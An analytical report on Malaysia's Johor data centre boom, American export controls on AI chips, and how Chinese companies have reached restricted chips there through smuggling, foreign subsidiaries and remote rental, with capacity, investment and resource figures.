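# Malaysia's Data Centre Boom and American Pressure over AI Chips Diverted to China

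## AI chips, American export rules and the routes around them

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, has become the fastest-growing data centre hub in Southeast Asia since 2019. Its data centres run largely on American chips, and they rent much of their computing power to Chinese companies that are not allowed to buy the chips themselves. The United States objects to this renting and also suspects that some of the hardware is sent on to China. It has pressed Malaysia and its neighbours to tighten their rules.

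Malaysia has authority over the data centre building, the operator and the port, while the United States asserts authority over the chip wherever it goes. This raises the questions of whose rules bind when the two sets differ, and how quickly a host government (the government of the country where a data centre stands) changes and enforces its rules once Washington applies pressure. Answering them requires some legal background. For much of the time between 2022 and late 2026, a Chinese company could plausibly use a restricted chip in Johor without anyone breaking a rule. Whether someone had broken one often depended on who owned the chip and where the owner was headquartered.

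### Chips, data centres and megawatts

In this report, an AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models that is powerful enough to fall under American export controls. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, and its H100 is the usual unit of comparison. Developers train a model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that shape its output. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models require large clusters of chips, and that leading developers have raised the computing power behind their biggest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade.

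An AI data centre is a building that houses a cluster of AI chips and supplies it with electricity, cooling and fast links between the chips. Some operators own the chips and rent out computing power. A company that mainly does this is called a neocloud. Other operators offer colocation, which means they provide space, power and cooling for a customer's own machines. Export law can treat the two arrangements very differently because the operator buys the chips in the first and the customer buys them in the second.

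Operators seldom publish how many chips they hold, so analysts estimate from electricity use instead. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that large facilities' electricity is already metered and can serve as a rough proxy for computing. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so a megawatt could run at most about 1,400 of them, and fewer once servers, networking and cooling are included. By Ansari's figures, training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

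Electricity use is a limited proxy because a meter reading does not show whether a data centre is training AI or running climate simulations, or who its customer is. Capacity figures also need to be labelled as operating, approved or requested, because the three can differ many times over for the same place. Operating capacity is power for machines already running, approved capacity covers projects with official permission, and requested capacity is the maximum that projects have asked the grid to supply.

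### The American controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). At first, the licence requirement for chips applied only to China and Macau. BIS justified the controls by saying that advanced AI could help foreign forces plan faster, run autonomous weapons systems and sift huge amounts of data to track citizens.

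A chip needed a licence if it passed two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The current measure of processing power, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800, which is above the threshold of 4,800.

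Nvidia responded by designing two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, with link speeds below the threshold, which was legal. According to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily, American officials intended the next round of controls to cover both.

BIS issued that round on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. It dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. According to a guide by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data centre chip now needed a regular licence for controlled destinations if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. The density test covers smaller modern chips that a buyer might acquire in large numbers, but not old, inefficient ones. Weaker data centre chips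 and the strongest gaming chips faced lighter rules. A seller could ship them without a licence even to a Chinese company's subsidiary, as long as the subsidiary was outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries.

An American rule can govern a sale between two foreign companies in Johor because the licence requirements attach to the goods. They cover export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfer between parties inside a single country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover chips made abroad with American equipment. This is important because the factories that make Nvidia's chips are mostly in Taiwan.

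### Why Vietnam needed a licence and Malaysia did not

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the controls beyond China using country lists it already kept for other purposes. Country group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for all three groups, except for countries that also belong to certain friendly groups, such as Israel and Cyprus. By CSET's count, this added 43 countries.

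The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Vietnam in country group D:1 but does not list Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia in any D group. Nvidia told its investors within days that sales to some further countries would need a licence, and *US restricts China’s access to some NVIDIA chips, Vietnam consequently impacted* (Tri Duc, 2023) reported that Vietnam was one of them. BIS justified the wider scope by the risk that chips would move on to China, but group membership reflected older worries about arms and missiles and was a poor guide to where the data centres were about to be built.

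The gap was smaller in practice, at least for buyers with no Chinese parent, because BIS presumed that it would approve their applications in countries such as Vietnam. But the applications let American officials review each sale before it happened. They had no such review for sales to Johor until November 2026, when a new rule imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

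Most purchases of AI chips for Malaysia needed no licence, but there was one large exception. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence to supply AI chips anywhere in the world if it knew that they were for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS was concerned about Chinese companies "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and continuing to train their models there. A rule based only on destination could not have stopped them, because the chips would have gone legally to Malaysia and the buyer would have been a Malaysian company on paper. CSET notes that BIS had never before used a customer's headquarters in this way to prevent circumvention.

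In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for AI chips going to any country. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

All of these rules apply at the moment of sale or shipment. Ansari observes that export controls depend on being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud, but that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. American officials can refuse a licence, but they cannot enter a server hall in Johor or open a crate at a Malaysian port. Malaysian officials can, which is why their cooperation is so valuable to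 the United States.

### Smuggling the hardware into China

Chinese users gained access to restricted chips in three ways: smuggling, buying through a company abroad, and renting. Smuggling means moving the chips into China without the required American licence. For example, a trader in Kuala Lumpur might order servers for a data centre in Johor, then repack them and send them to Shenzhen.

American law has forbidden this since October 2022. The shipment to Shenzhen is a re-export to China, even though the trader is Malaysian and the servers needed no licence to enter Malaysia. A manufacturer that knows the real destination also breaks the law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since relaxed the policy for certain chips bound for China. Exporters must still apply for a licence, but the bureau now reviews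 applications for those chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

Malaysia enforces its own export law, the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, rather than American rules. The Act requires a permit for goods on its Strategic Items List and, through a catch-all control, for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. The list had no specific entry for AI chips. Until July 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips, a trader who declared the cargo truthfully could therefore quite possibly send it to China without breaking Malaysian export law. A false customs declaration, however, is an offence whatever the goods. In Singapore, too, the first charges concerned deceit. In February 2025, prosecutors there accused three men of fraud over what they had told server suppliers about where the equipment was going.

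### Buying through a company abroad

In this route, a Chinese company buys the chips through a subsidiary or affiliate abroad and keeps them outside China. For example, an internet company in Beijing could set up a subsidiary in Singapore that buys H100s and installs them in rented space in Johor.

The headquarters test meant that the sale needed an American licence from 17 November 2023. Before then, it needed one only if some other restriction applied to the buyer. The test's weak point was that sellers might not know who owned the buyer, since a company with local directors and an obscure chain of owners may look Malaysian to a server maker. In 2023 BIS asked for public comment on whether sellers could get the information they needed to identify such companies. Its January 2025 rule cited credible reporting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in various uncontrolled destinations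 to buy controlled chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licensing provision. When BIS declared in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, exporters had reason to wonder whether the headquarters requirement still applied. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, clarified that the requirement was still in force because it was older than the Diffusion Rule.

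That reading is tenable, though convenient. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. NTD's news report *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says more bluntly that the administration "left the door open" for a year, and that nobody could say how many chips had gone through. BIS did not try to reverse those sales, and until further notice bona fide data centre operators could keep using and servicing the chips they had. Purchases of this kind between May 2025 and May 2026 are therefore best described as disputed. Those made without a licence in the previous 18 months are best described as illegal if the seller knew about the buyer's Chinese parent. Malaysian law had no equivalent headquarters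 test, so a Chinese parent did not make the purchase unlawful in Malaysia.

### Renting by remote access

Remote access means using chips over a network while they stay in a data centre in another country. For example, a Malaysian neocloud might lawfully buy chips and install them in servers it owns in Johor. An engineer in Hangzhou could then log in to those servers, upload data, train a model and download the weights.

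As CSET read the new controls in 2023, Chinese companies could no longer buy the chips for their own data centres abroad, but they could still rent them from any cloud provider headquartered outside the arms-embargoed countries, including American providers. CSET expected BIS to address this gap in the coming year, but BIS took three years. BIS had also seen the gap, since in its 2023 rule it asked the public what further regulation might be warranted for customers who develop powerful AI models on rented infrastructure. It probably would not have asked this if it believed the practice was already illegal.

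Even so, renting always carried some legal risk. The headquarters test applies when a Chinese company is a party to the chip transaction, and the 2023 rule counts an "end-user" as a party. If a neocloud orders a cluster to fill a contract with one Chinese customer, and the server maker knows this, the customer is arguably the end user.

The argument intensified in November 2026, when BIS for the first time required a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS called the change a "logical extension" of the existing requirement, according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), which implies that the old rule did not go as far. Yet BIS also used the new rule to make claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access deployments. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Given BIS's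 own 2023 question, the firm's doubts look justified for the ordinary case, in which a provider with no Chinese parent bought chips for general use and then rented some of them out. The legal status of clusters bought to order for a single Chinese customer is harder to judge.

Malaysian law did not forbid the practice. As of 12 November 2026, the government was still considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to a Reuters report cited by the South Korean journalist Park Ji-eun (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

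## How Johor became a data centre hub, 2019 to 2026

Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021. By August 2026 it had 1,110 megawatts of live capacity, the third most in Asia-Pacific after Tokyo and Singapore. Mustaffa (2026) reported these figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank in *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries*.

### Singapore's pause on new data centres

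Singapore was already Southeast Asia's main data centre hub when it stopped approving new ones in 2019. Data centres used 7% of its electricity by then, and Singapore imports both power and water, as Chandler (2025) explains in *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*. The pause lasted until January 2022.

Singapore then allowed new data centres again, but made operators compete for small allocations of capacity. Koh (2026), in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*, describes two rounds. In the first, which opened in July 2022, Singapore awarded 80 megawatts in total to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. In the second, in August 2026, it awarded 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, which beat more than 16 other proposals. The winners had to promise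 efficient equipment, liquid cooling and green energy for at least half of the new capacity. The two rounds released 280 megawatts, less than the estimated size of one campus in Johor.

### What Johor offered

A company that could not expand in Singapore could build in Johor and stay close to its Singapore offices and networks. The drive from central Singapore to the border takes about 40 minutes. Jabez Tan of the research firm Structure Research notes in Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* that operators can connect to Singapore over land. Johor also had large tracts of cheap land, much of it former plantation, and relatively cheap electricity.

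Fast access to electricity was perhaps as important as its price. In 2023 Tenaga Nasional, Malaysia's main electricity utility, launched a fast track called the Green Lane Pathway. Chandler reports that the scheme aimed to cut the time to connect a data centre to the grid from more than three years to 12 months.

Tax incentives helped too. According to The Diplomat's *Johor and Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) offers qualifying operators income tax exemptions and lower import duties. A scheme from 2022 adds a tax allowance worth 100% of qualifying capital spending. The allowance is generous to data centre operators because they spend most of their money on buildings and machines before they earn anything.

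The arrival of large AI models then changed what made a good location for a data centre. Older services such as online gaming, stock trading and video streaming work poorly when data takes too long to travel between the user and the data centre, so operators pay a premium to be near their customers. Training a model takes days or weeks of continuous computation, with no user waiting for a reply. As Chandler points out, developers can therefore train models wherever land and power are cheap, and Johor could compete for customers well beyond Singapore.

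### Growth period by period

Little of the boom happened during Singapore's pause. Johor's capacity was still only about 10 megawatts in 2021, two years in, and the state had about a dozen data centres running or under construction in 2022. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes Johor as the overwhelming beneficiary of the moratorium and puts the benefit at US$35 billion. Chandler attributes much of the boom to the global rush for computing power after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The timing supports Chandler's explanation, because although the pause brought operators to Johor, most of the money came after Singapore had lifted it.

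Malaysia attracted at least RM210.4 billion (US$51.4 billion) of data centre investment in 2023 and 2024, according to government data reported by Nikkei Asia, and most of it went to Johor. Knight Frank's total for those two years is somewhat lower, at more than US$10 billion in 2023 and about three times as much in 2024. Dedi Iskandar of the market research firm datacenterHawk estimated that Johor had passed 900 megawatts of data centre capacity by late 2025. He said Johor had taken three years to build that much, compared with 12 to 14 years for Singapore.

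Approvals kept rising in 2026. MIDA approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data centre and cloud computing investment in the first nine months, Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. That was 35.2% of all investment approved in Malaysia, and it came from 86 projects. Xinhua's *Malaysia's approved investments rise 20.7 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) puts the total at RM350.4 billion across 4,387 projects, so data centres and cloud computing made up about 2% of the projects approved.

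Approved investment is what companies plan to spend, often over several years. The same Xinhua report implies that Malaysia approved about RM151 billion of foreign investment of all kinds in the first nine months of 2025. *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, puts foreign direct investment for the whole year at RM66 billion. The two measures count different things, but such a wide gap is a good reason not to treat approvals as money spent.

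### Operating, approved and requested capacity

On 4 November 2026 the Minister of Investment, Trade and Industry, Johari Ghani, told reporters that Malaysia had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. This cannot be the power that operating data centres currently use. According to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026), the energy ministry expects the entire country to need 22,500 megawatts in 2027, with data centres accounting for 11% of power use. Applying that share to the total gives roughly 2,500 megawatts. The ministry expects data centres to account for 21% of a much larger total in 2050, and the same calculation gives about 10,500 megawatts, still less than half the minister's figure.

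The best figure for operating capacity in Johor is Knight Frank's 1,110 megawatts. In July 2026, the real estate firm JLL put planned capacity, including projects under construction, at 7,000 megawatts. It called this an eightfold increase, which implies that about 875 megawatts were operating. The data firm DC Byte had already counted more than 1,500 megawatts in Johor in 2024, but that count probably included capacity that was not yet operating.

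Approved capacity lies between the operating and requested figures. In late 2025 Lee Ting Han, a member of Johor's state cabinet, told Nikkei Asia that the state had 15 data centres operating, 11 under construction and 25 more approved, with a combined capacity of 5,300 megawatts. About a year later, the state agency Invest Johor counted 65 projects at various stages of approval, while the tracking website Baxtel listed 31 operating facilities. Pinsent Masons counts 187 operating and planned data centres in Malaysia, 76 of them in Johor. Some of these counts may treat a campus as one data centre, while others may treat it as several.

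National approvals are at an even earlier stage. A federal Data Centre Task Force has vetted projects since February 2025. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) told parliament that the task force had approved 60 projects in Peninsular Malaysia, worth RM368.39 billion, by 1 November 2026. Only four were operating, while 13 were under construction and 43 were still being planned, according to Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion*. Two weeks earlier, the Digital Ministry had counted only 27 approvals since the task force began, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). The two ministries were presumably counting different stages of approval, since the task force is unlikely to have approved 33 projects in a fortnight.

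### Why signed power contracts overstate what operators will build

An electricity contract sets the maximum power a site may draw, and operators usually want enough to expand later. A company might sign for 200 megawatts, open one 50-megawatt building and wait for customers before starting the next. The utility has to plan for the full 200 megawatts even though the site may never use more than 50.

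Operators also have a financial reason to sign early. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, whom Mustaffa quotes anonymously, said companies sign large contracts to lock in energy prices before AI demand arrives. The profit from having power available can exceed the penalty for not using it. The manager said operators may have reserved half of this capacity for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the American rule of November 2026. One anonymous source is weak evidence for the estimates of half, but the incentive is easier to believe because it exists wherever grid connections are scarce and penalties are low.

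Some projects had already failed for other reasons. The developers UEM Sunrise and Logos cancelled a 350-megawatt data centre in Johor in 2025, a year after announcing it, citing a change of business strategy. Several analysts and executives told Nikkei Asia that operators were probably building ahead of demand. Robert Cheng of BofA Global Research disagreed, saying computing power was still in short supply. Both views could be right, since a worldwide shortage of chips does not guarantee tenants for every data centre in Johor.

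### Who builds and runs the data centres

The largest cloud companies build mainly for their own services. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have invested in Johor, and Google plans to spend US$15 billion in Malaysia. They can fill a building with their own machines and have customers around the world, so they depend less on any single tenant.

Most of the other large operators need to find tenants. DayOne, formerly the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS, runs campuses at Nusajaya and Kempas in Johor. Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, was another early arrival, and The Diplomat's article describes ByteDance as its anchor client. The others include Australia's AirTrunk and Singapore's Princeton Digital Group, which opened the first phase of a US$1.5 billion, 150-megawatt campus at Sedenak Tech Park in 2024 and planned a second, 200-megawatt campus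 nearby.

YTL, a Malaysian utility group, leases out space in its Johor data centre park and also provides computing itself. It is equipping the park with Nvidia servers, partly to give Malaysia AI computing under domestic control. Its partner is Wiwynn, a Taiwanese company that builds servers in Johor.

The customers include American AI developers as well as Chinese companies. In September 2026 OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with the Australian developer Firmus for capacity at two Malaysian sites (Wang, 2026, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*). If Washington cut off Chinese demand, American demand could therefore replace some of it, though perhaps not in the same buildings or on the same terms.

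### How much computing power is at DayOne Nusajaya?

*DayOne Nusajaya*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one large Johor campus had 473 megawatts of power for computing equipment and computing power equivalent to 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2026. It puts the capital cost at US$17.9 billion.

Epoch AI tracks each building's construction with satellite and drone images and estimates its power from the cooling equipment. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling limits how many machines a building can run. Epoch AI checks the estimate against DayOne's public statements, then converts power into computing capacity by assuming which chips were available when each building opened and how efficient they were.

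| Date | Basis of the estimate | Power | H100-equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | DayOne's figures for buildings 1 and 2 | 50 MW | 34,000 | US$1.9bn |
| 22 January 2026 | Buildings 3 to 6 look complete | 240 MW | 282,000 | US$9.1bn |
| 5 April 2026 | Buildings 7 to 10 look mostly complete, but work continues | 240 MW | 282,000 | US$9.1bn |
| 2 October 2026 | Epoch AI assumes that buildings 7 to 10 are finished and full | 473 MW | 584,000 | US$17.9bn |

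The campus's computing capacity depends heavily on which chips it uses. The first two buildings work out at 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt and the later ones at about 1,300. Epoch AI believes that the campus uses both H100s and Nvidia's newer B300s, which do more computing per watt, and the higher ratio suggests that Epoch assigns the B300s to the later buildings. At 680 per megawatt, 473 megawatts would support only about 320,000 H100-equivalents.

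The October estimate also depends on buildings that Epoch AI had not seen finished. Its latest high-resolution satellite image is from March 2026. In April the last four buildings were still under construction at the edges, and Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and another three to reach full capacity. Slightly more than half of the 584,000 figure depends on that schedule.

A safer estimate for January 2026 is therefore 240 megawatts and 282,000 H100-equivalents. DayOne's statements support the power figure fairly well. The company said that month it had 390 megawatts in service across Johor, most of it at Nusajaya, although its total included three older buildings that Epoch AI leaves out. The chip figure has less support, because a photograph of a completed building cannot show whether the racks inside are full or what is in them.

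Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown, so its estimate cannot settle whether the American headquarters test applied to their purchase.

### Water, power and neighbours

Johor had trouble supplying water and electricity before the data centres came. The state rationed water during a drought in 2016, and parts of it ran short again in April 2024. The mayor of Johor Bahru, Mohd Noorazam Osman, told an investor conference that people were "too hyped up about data centers" and that the state did not have enough water and power.

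The state has since turned projects away. Malaysian authorities rejected a handful of applications in 2024 for failing efficiency and sustainability standards. In late 2025 Johor banned two categories of data centre that could need as much as 50 million litres of water a day. Lee told Nikkei Asia that the state would reject new applicants that wanted liquid cooling unless they changed their designs, because the first of three new water supply facilities would not open until June 2027.

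Liquid cooling suits dense racks of AI chips, and a closed circuit can reuse its water. Japan's NTT plans such a circuit for its data centre in Johor, and the Chinese operator ZDATA says it uses only treated wastewater.

The electricity problem will take longer to fix. The research firm BMI expects Johor's new data centres to need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). This equals a constant draw of about 3,400 megawatts. The demand would be 18% of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity supply, up from 6% in 2026, and more than 90% of the expected net growth in generation. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to make up about 40% of Johor's own electricity demand by 2035, according to Hsiao's *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (2026).

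BMI thinks grid connections may be a worse bottleneck than generation. Tenaga Nasional plans to spend RM43 billion on the grid, but major projects usually take five to ten years, while DayOne went from clearing land at Nusajaya to running its first buildings in about 18 months. New data centres must now show they have their own power and water supplies before they connect. Officials have also identified a 9,000-megawatt gap in gas-fired capacity that they need to fill by 2032, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). Data centres reached a record 9.3% of national power consumption in one week of August 2026.

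Chandler reports that the government expects data centres to pay a premium for water and power, and that early signs suggested they would accept it. The energy ministry also plans a separate wholesale electricity market for large users. A premium could protect households from some of the cost, but it would weaken one of Johor's original attractions.

Household comparisons give only a rough sense of scale. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50-megawatt data centre can use as much water as 2,200 households and as much electricity as 22,000. Chandler estimates that a centre of 40 to 50 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 125,000 homes. The electricity estimates differ almost sixfold because they depend on how hard the machines run and how much power a household uses.

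Residents have complained more about what they can see and hear. In February 2026 people in Iskandar Puteri, in southern Johor, protested against a data centre complex, partly over construction dust, in the first demonstrations of their kind in Malaysia. In the nearby Eco Botanic estate, a finance manager told Mustaffa that she had put her new RM1 million house up for sale after a 64-megawatt data centre and transmission pylons went up near it. Only two potential buyers had enquired in six months.

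Johor had 4,222 completed homes and 9,946 serviced apartments unsold in the first half of 2026, the most in Malaysia. Sellers throughout the state therefore faced a weak market, and pylons may not be the main reason that homes near them were hard to sell. The Straits Times found more than 200 transmission towers around Iskandar Puteri and estimated that a fifth were new since late 2025, but it could not tell how many served data centres. Scientific evidence does not show a health risk at the distances involved. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, argued that buyers still avoid homes near pylons because of their look and stigma.

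### Overflow to Batam and Thailand

Batam, an Indonesian island close to Singapore, has some of the same advantages as Johor. Peter Huang, an executive at the lubricant and cooling company Castrol, calls Johor, Singapore and Batam the "golden triangle" of AI data centres in Asia. The chief executive of GDS told investors in 2024 that the three together were becoming one of the world's largest markets. Both men's companies do business in that market. Johor has had by far the largest documented growth of the three since 2019.

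Thailand competes with Johor more directly for large campuses because it has more land and a larger population than Malaysia. Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, said in July 2026 that stricter vetting in Malaysia could push investment to other countries. He was already seeing more enquiries about Thailand, where developers were building larger campuses in the south. He still rated Johor among the most stable locations for infrastructure, government support and resources.

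### What Malaysia gains

The data centres have added to Malaysian output. The economy grew 5.5% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, and AsiaOne's *Data centre boom powers Malaysia's Q3 GDP to 5.5% expansion, DOSM says* (2026) describes the boom as a core driver of construction, digital services, electronics manufacturing and investment. In the previous quarter, construction had grown 6.5% and services 5.9%, and central bank data linked both partly to data centres. The industry's contribution looks smaller in output figures than in investment figures. An imported server counts as investment, but GDP subtracts imports, so buying the server adds almost nothing to Malaysian output until someone rents it.

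Supporters also expect data centres to attract other industries. Tan of Structure Research argues that data centre hubs attract submarine cables and further investment, as Singapore did. There is some evidence of this in Johor, where Wiwynn and the American company Supermicro have set up near the data centres and the Taiwanese company FIC has opened a factory for optical components.

Data centres pay well but employ few people. The central bank estimates that entry-level roles pay RM3,000 to RM7,000 a month and experienced ones RM10,000 to RM30,000, compared with a national median of about RM2,793. MITI's benchmark is one or two permanent workers per megawatt. A 200-megawatt data centre would employ 1,600 to 2,400 people at a time during 18 to 36 months of construction, and 200 to 400 once it was running. MITI counted 8,435 jobs created in the whole industry as of November 2026.

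Applying the benchmark to Epoch AI's estimate for Nusajaya gives between 473 and 946 permanent jobs for US$17.9 billion, or at least US$19 million per job. Much of that money presumably pays for foreign chips, so the ratio is a poor measure of the value of the building work, but it does explain why critics are unimpressed. The Star's *Data centre missteps?* (2026) asks whether welcoming the industry was one of the government's worst decisions on foreign investment. Ng Sze Han, who oversees investment policy in Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, said that data centres had historically brought limited spillover to the local economy. Selangor now requires 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems.

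The critics have the stronger case on permanent jobs, and the supporters on growth so far. But much of that growth comes from construction and will last only as long as companies keep starting new buildings. Malaysia has little demand of its own for AI chips, according to Peter Wu, who runs the supercomputing company Taiwan AI Cloud, so new data centres need foreign customers and American hardware. Iskandar warned in late 2025 that without certainty about chips, developers risked finishing data centres and finding "no takers". Lee likewise said that access to Nvidia's chips would profoundly affect whether the boom could last. This dependence gives Washington leverage over Malaysia, but Malaysia also has a financial reason not to police its data centres so strictly that customers leave.

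## Chinese companies renting American chips in Malaysia

Malaysian data centres depend on foreign customers, and Chinese companies are among the most important. Some use Malaysia to run shopping and video services for Southeast Asia. Others go there to use American AI chips that they are not allowed to buy. They usually rent the chips through several companies, none of which needs to know the whole arrangement.

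### How a rental works

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model on Nvidia chips in Johor. Its Singapore subsidiary signs a contract with a neocloud for a set amount of computing power over several years and pays a deposit. The neocloud orders servers from a manufacturer, which gets the chips from Nvidia. The neocloud leases a hall in another company's data centre, imports the servers and installs them. Engineers in China then use the servers remotely. The subsidiary pays the neocloud for the computing, and the neocloud pays the landlord for space and electricity.

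| Party | What it does | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Supplies the chips and vets the neocloud | The neocloud, some information about its customers, and the machines during a site visit |
| Server maker | Builds and delivers the servers | The buyer and the delivery address |
| Neocloud | Owns the servers and rents them out | The company on the contract, the accounts that log in, and how hard the machines are working |
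| Landlord | Provides the building, power and cooling | Its tenant, the tenant's machines and their electricity use |
| Contract customer | Pays for the computing | Which company or team is using it |
| User | Runs the workload | The data, the model and its purpose |

The neocloud can see more than the landlord, but even it may not know what its customer is computing. A customer that rents whole servers can install its own software and encrypt its stored data. The customer named in the contract may also be a subsidiary that exists mainly to sign contracts. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, notes that layers of intermediaries typically separate Chinese users from Nvidia, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is breaking American rules.

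A neocloud can find customers before or after it buys servers. Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, told the Journal that he had put US$5 million into a fund that leases out AI servers. The fund manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. The order matters legally because a sale to a neocloud that was buying for a particular Chinese customer may have needed an American licence even before November 2026.

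### How much of the demand is Chinese?

The clearest early figure comes from an August 2024 earnings call, in which William Huang, the chief executive of GDS, told analysts that around 70% of the company's customer mix in Southeast Asia was from China (GDS Holdings, 2024). He said that three of its roughly five customers there were Chinese, and that he expected an even split eventually. Three out of five is 60%, so the 70% presumably measures capacity or contract value. One of the non-Chinese customers was in Batam, so the Chinese share in Johor alone was probably higher.

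GDS had contracts for 388 megawatts outside mainland China at the time, and customers were using 101 megawatts of that. If the 70% refers to contracted capacity, Chinese customers had reserved about 270 megawatts. But GDS is a Chinese operator that built its business on Chinese internet companies, so Chinese companies probably made up a larger share of its customers than of Microsoft's or AirTrunk's.

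Two years later, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported a broader estimate from people in the industry, who believed that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, or some 700 megawatts, served the Chinese market. Teoh does not name these people or explain their method, so the estimate could be far off. It is consistent with GDS's forecast of an even split and with *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), in which the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market for computing power.

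None of these figures shows how many AI chips Chinese companies use, because a megawatt that delivers TikTok videos counts the same as one that trains a model. In The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions*, Joe Gao, a board member of an investment firm that specialises in Chinese AI businesses, said that tens of thousands of Chinese companies were using data centres in Malaysia, many of them to store data from shopping, social media and video businesses outside China. Alex Liew, chairman of the Malaysian technology trade association PIKOM, said in the same article that new Chinese investors were now mainly interested in training AI models and storing the data those models generate. He said running a data centre costs 30% less in Malaysia than in Singapore.

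### Nvidia's 49% cap

According to Teoh, Nvidia requires its cloud partners to hand over some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer.

The cap is a commercial condition with no force in Malaysian law. It applies to each partner separately, so the total computing power that Chinese companies may rent rises if Nvidia approves more neoclouds or existing ones grow. Landlords that only provide colocation can presumably fill a whole building with Chinese tenants, because they are not selling computing power. The cap is therefore not evidence for the estimate that half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market, although the two figures are similar.

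Nvidia's vetting became much stricter in 2026. The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports* cites three people familiar with the matter, who told the Financial Times about a review covering Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of Nvidia's previous customers, particularly neoclouds, failed the initial review and were removed from its list, though they could make changes and reapply. Either the earlier checks had been lenient or Nvidia had raised its standard under American pressure. In either case, the earlier approvals seem like weak evidence that a neocloud's customers were acceptable to Washington.

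### ByteDance and Alibaba

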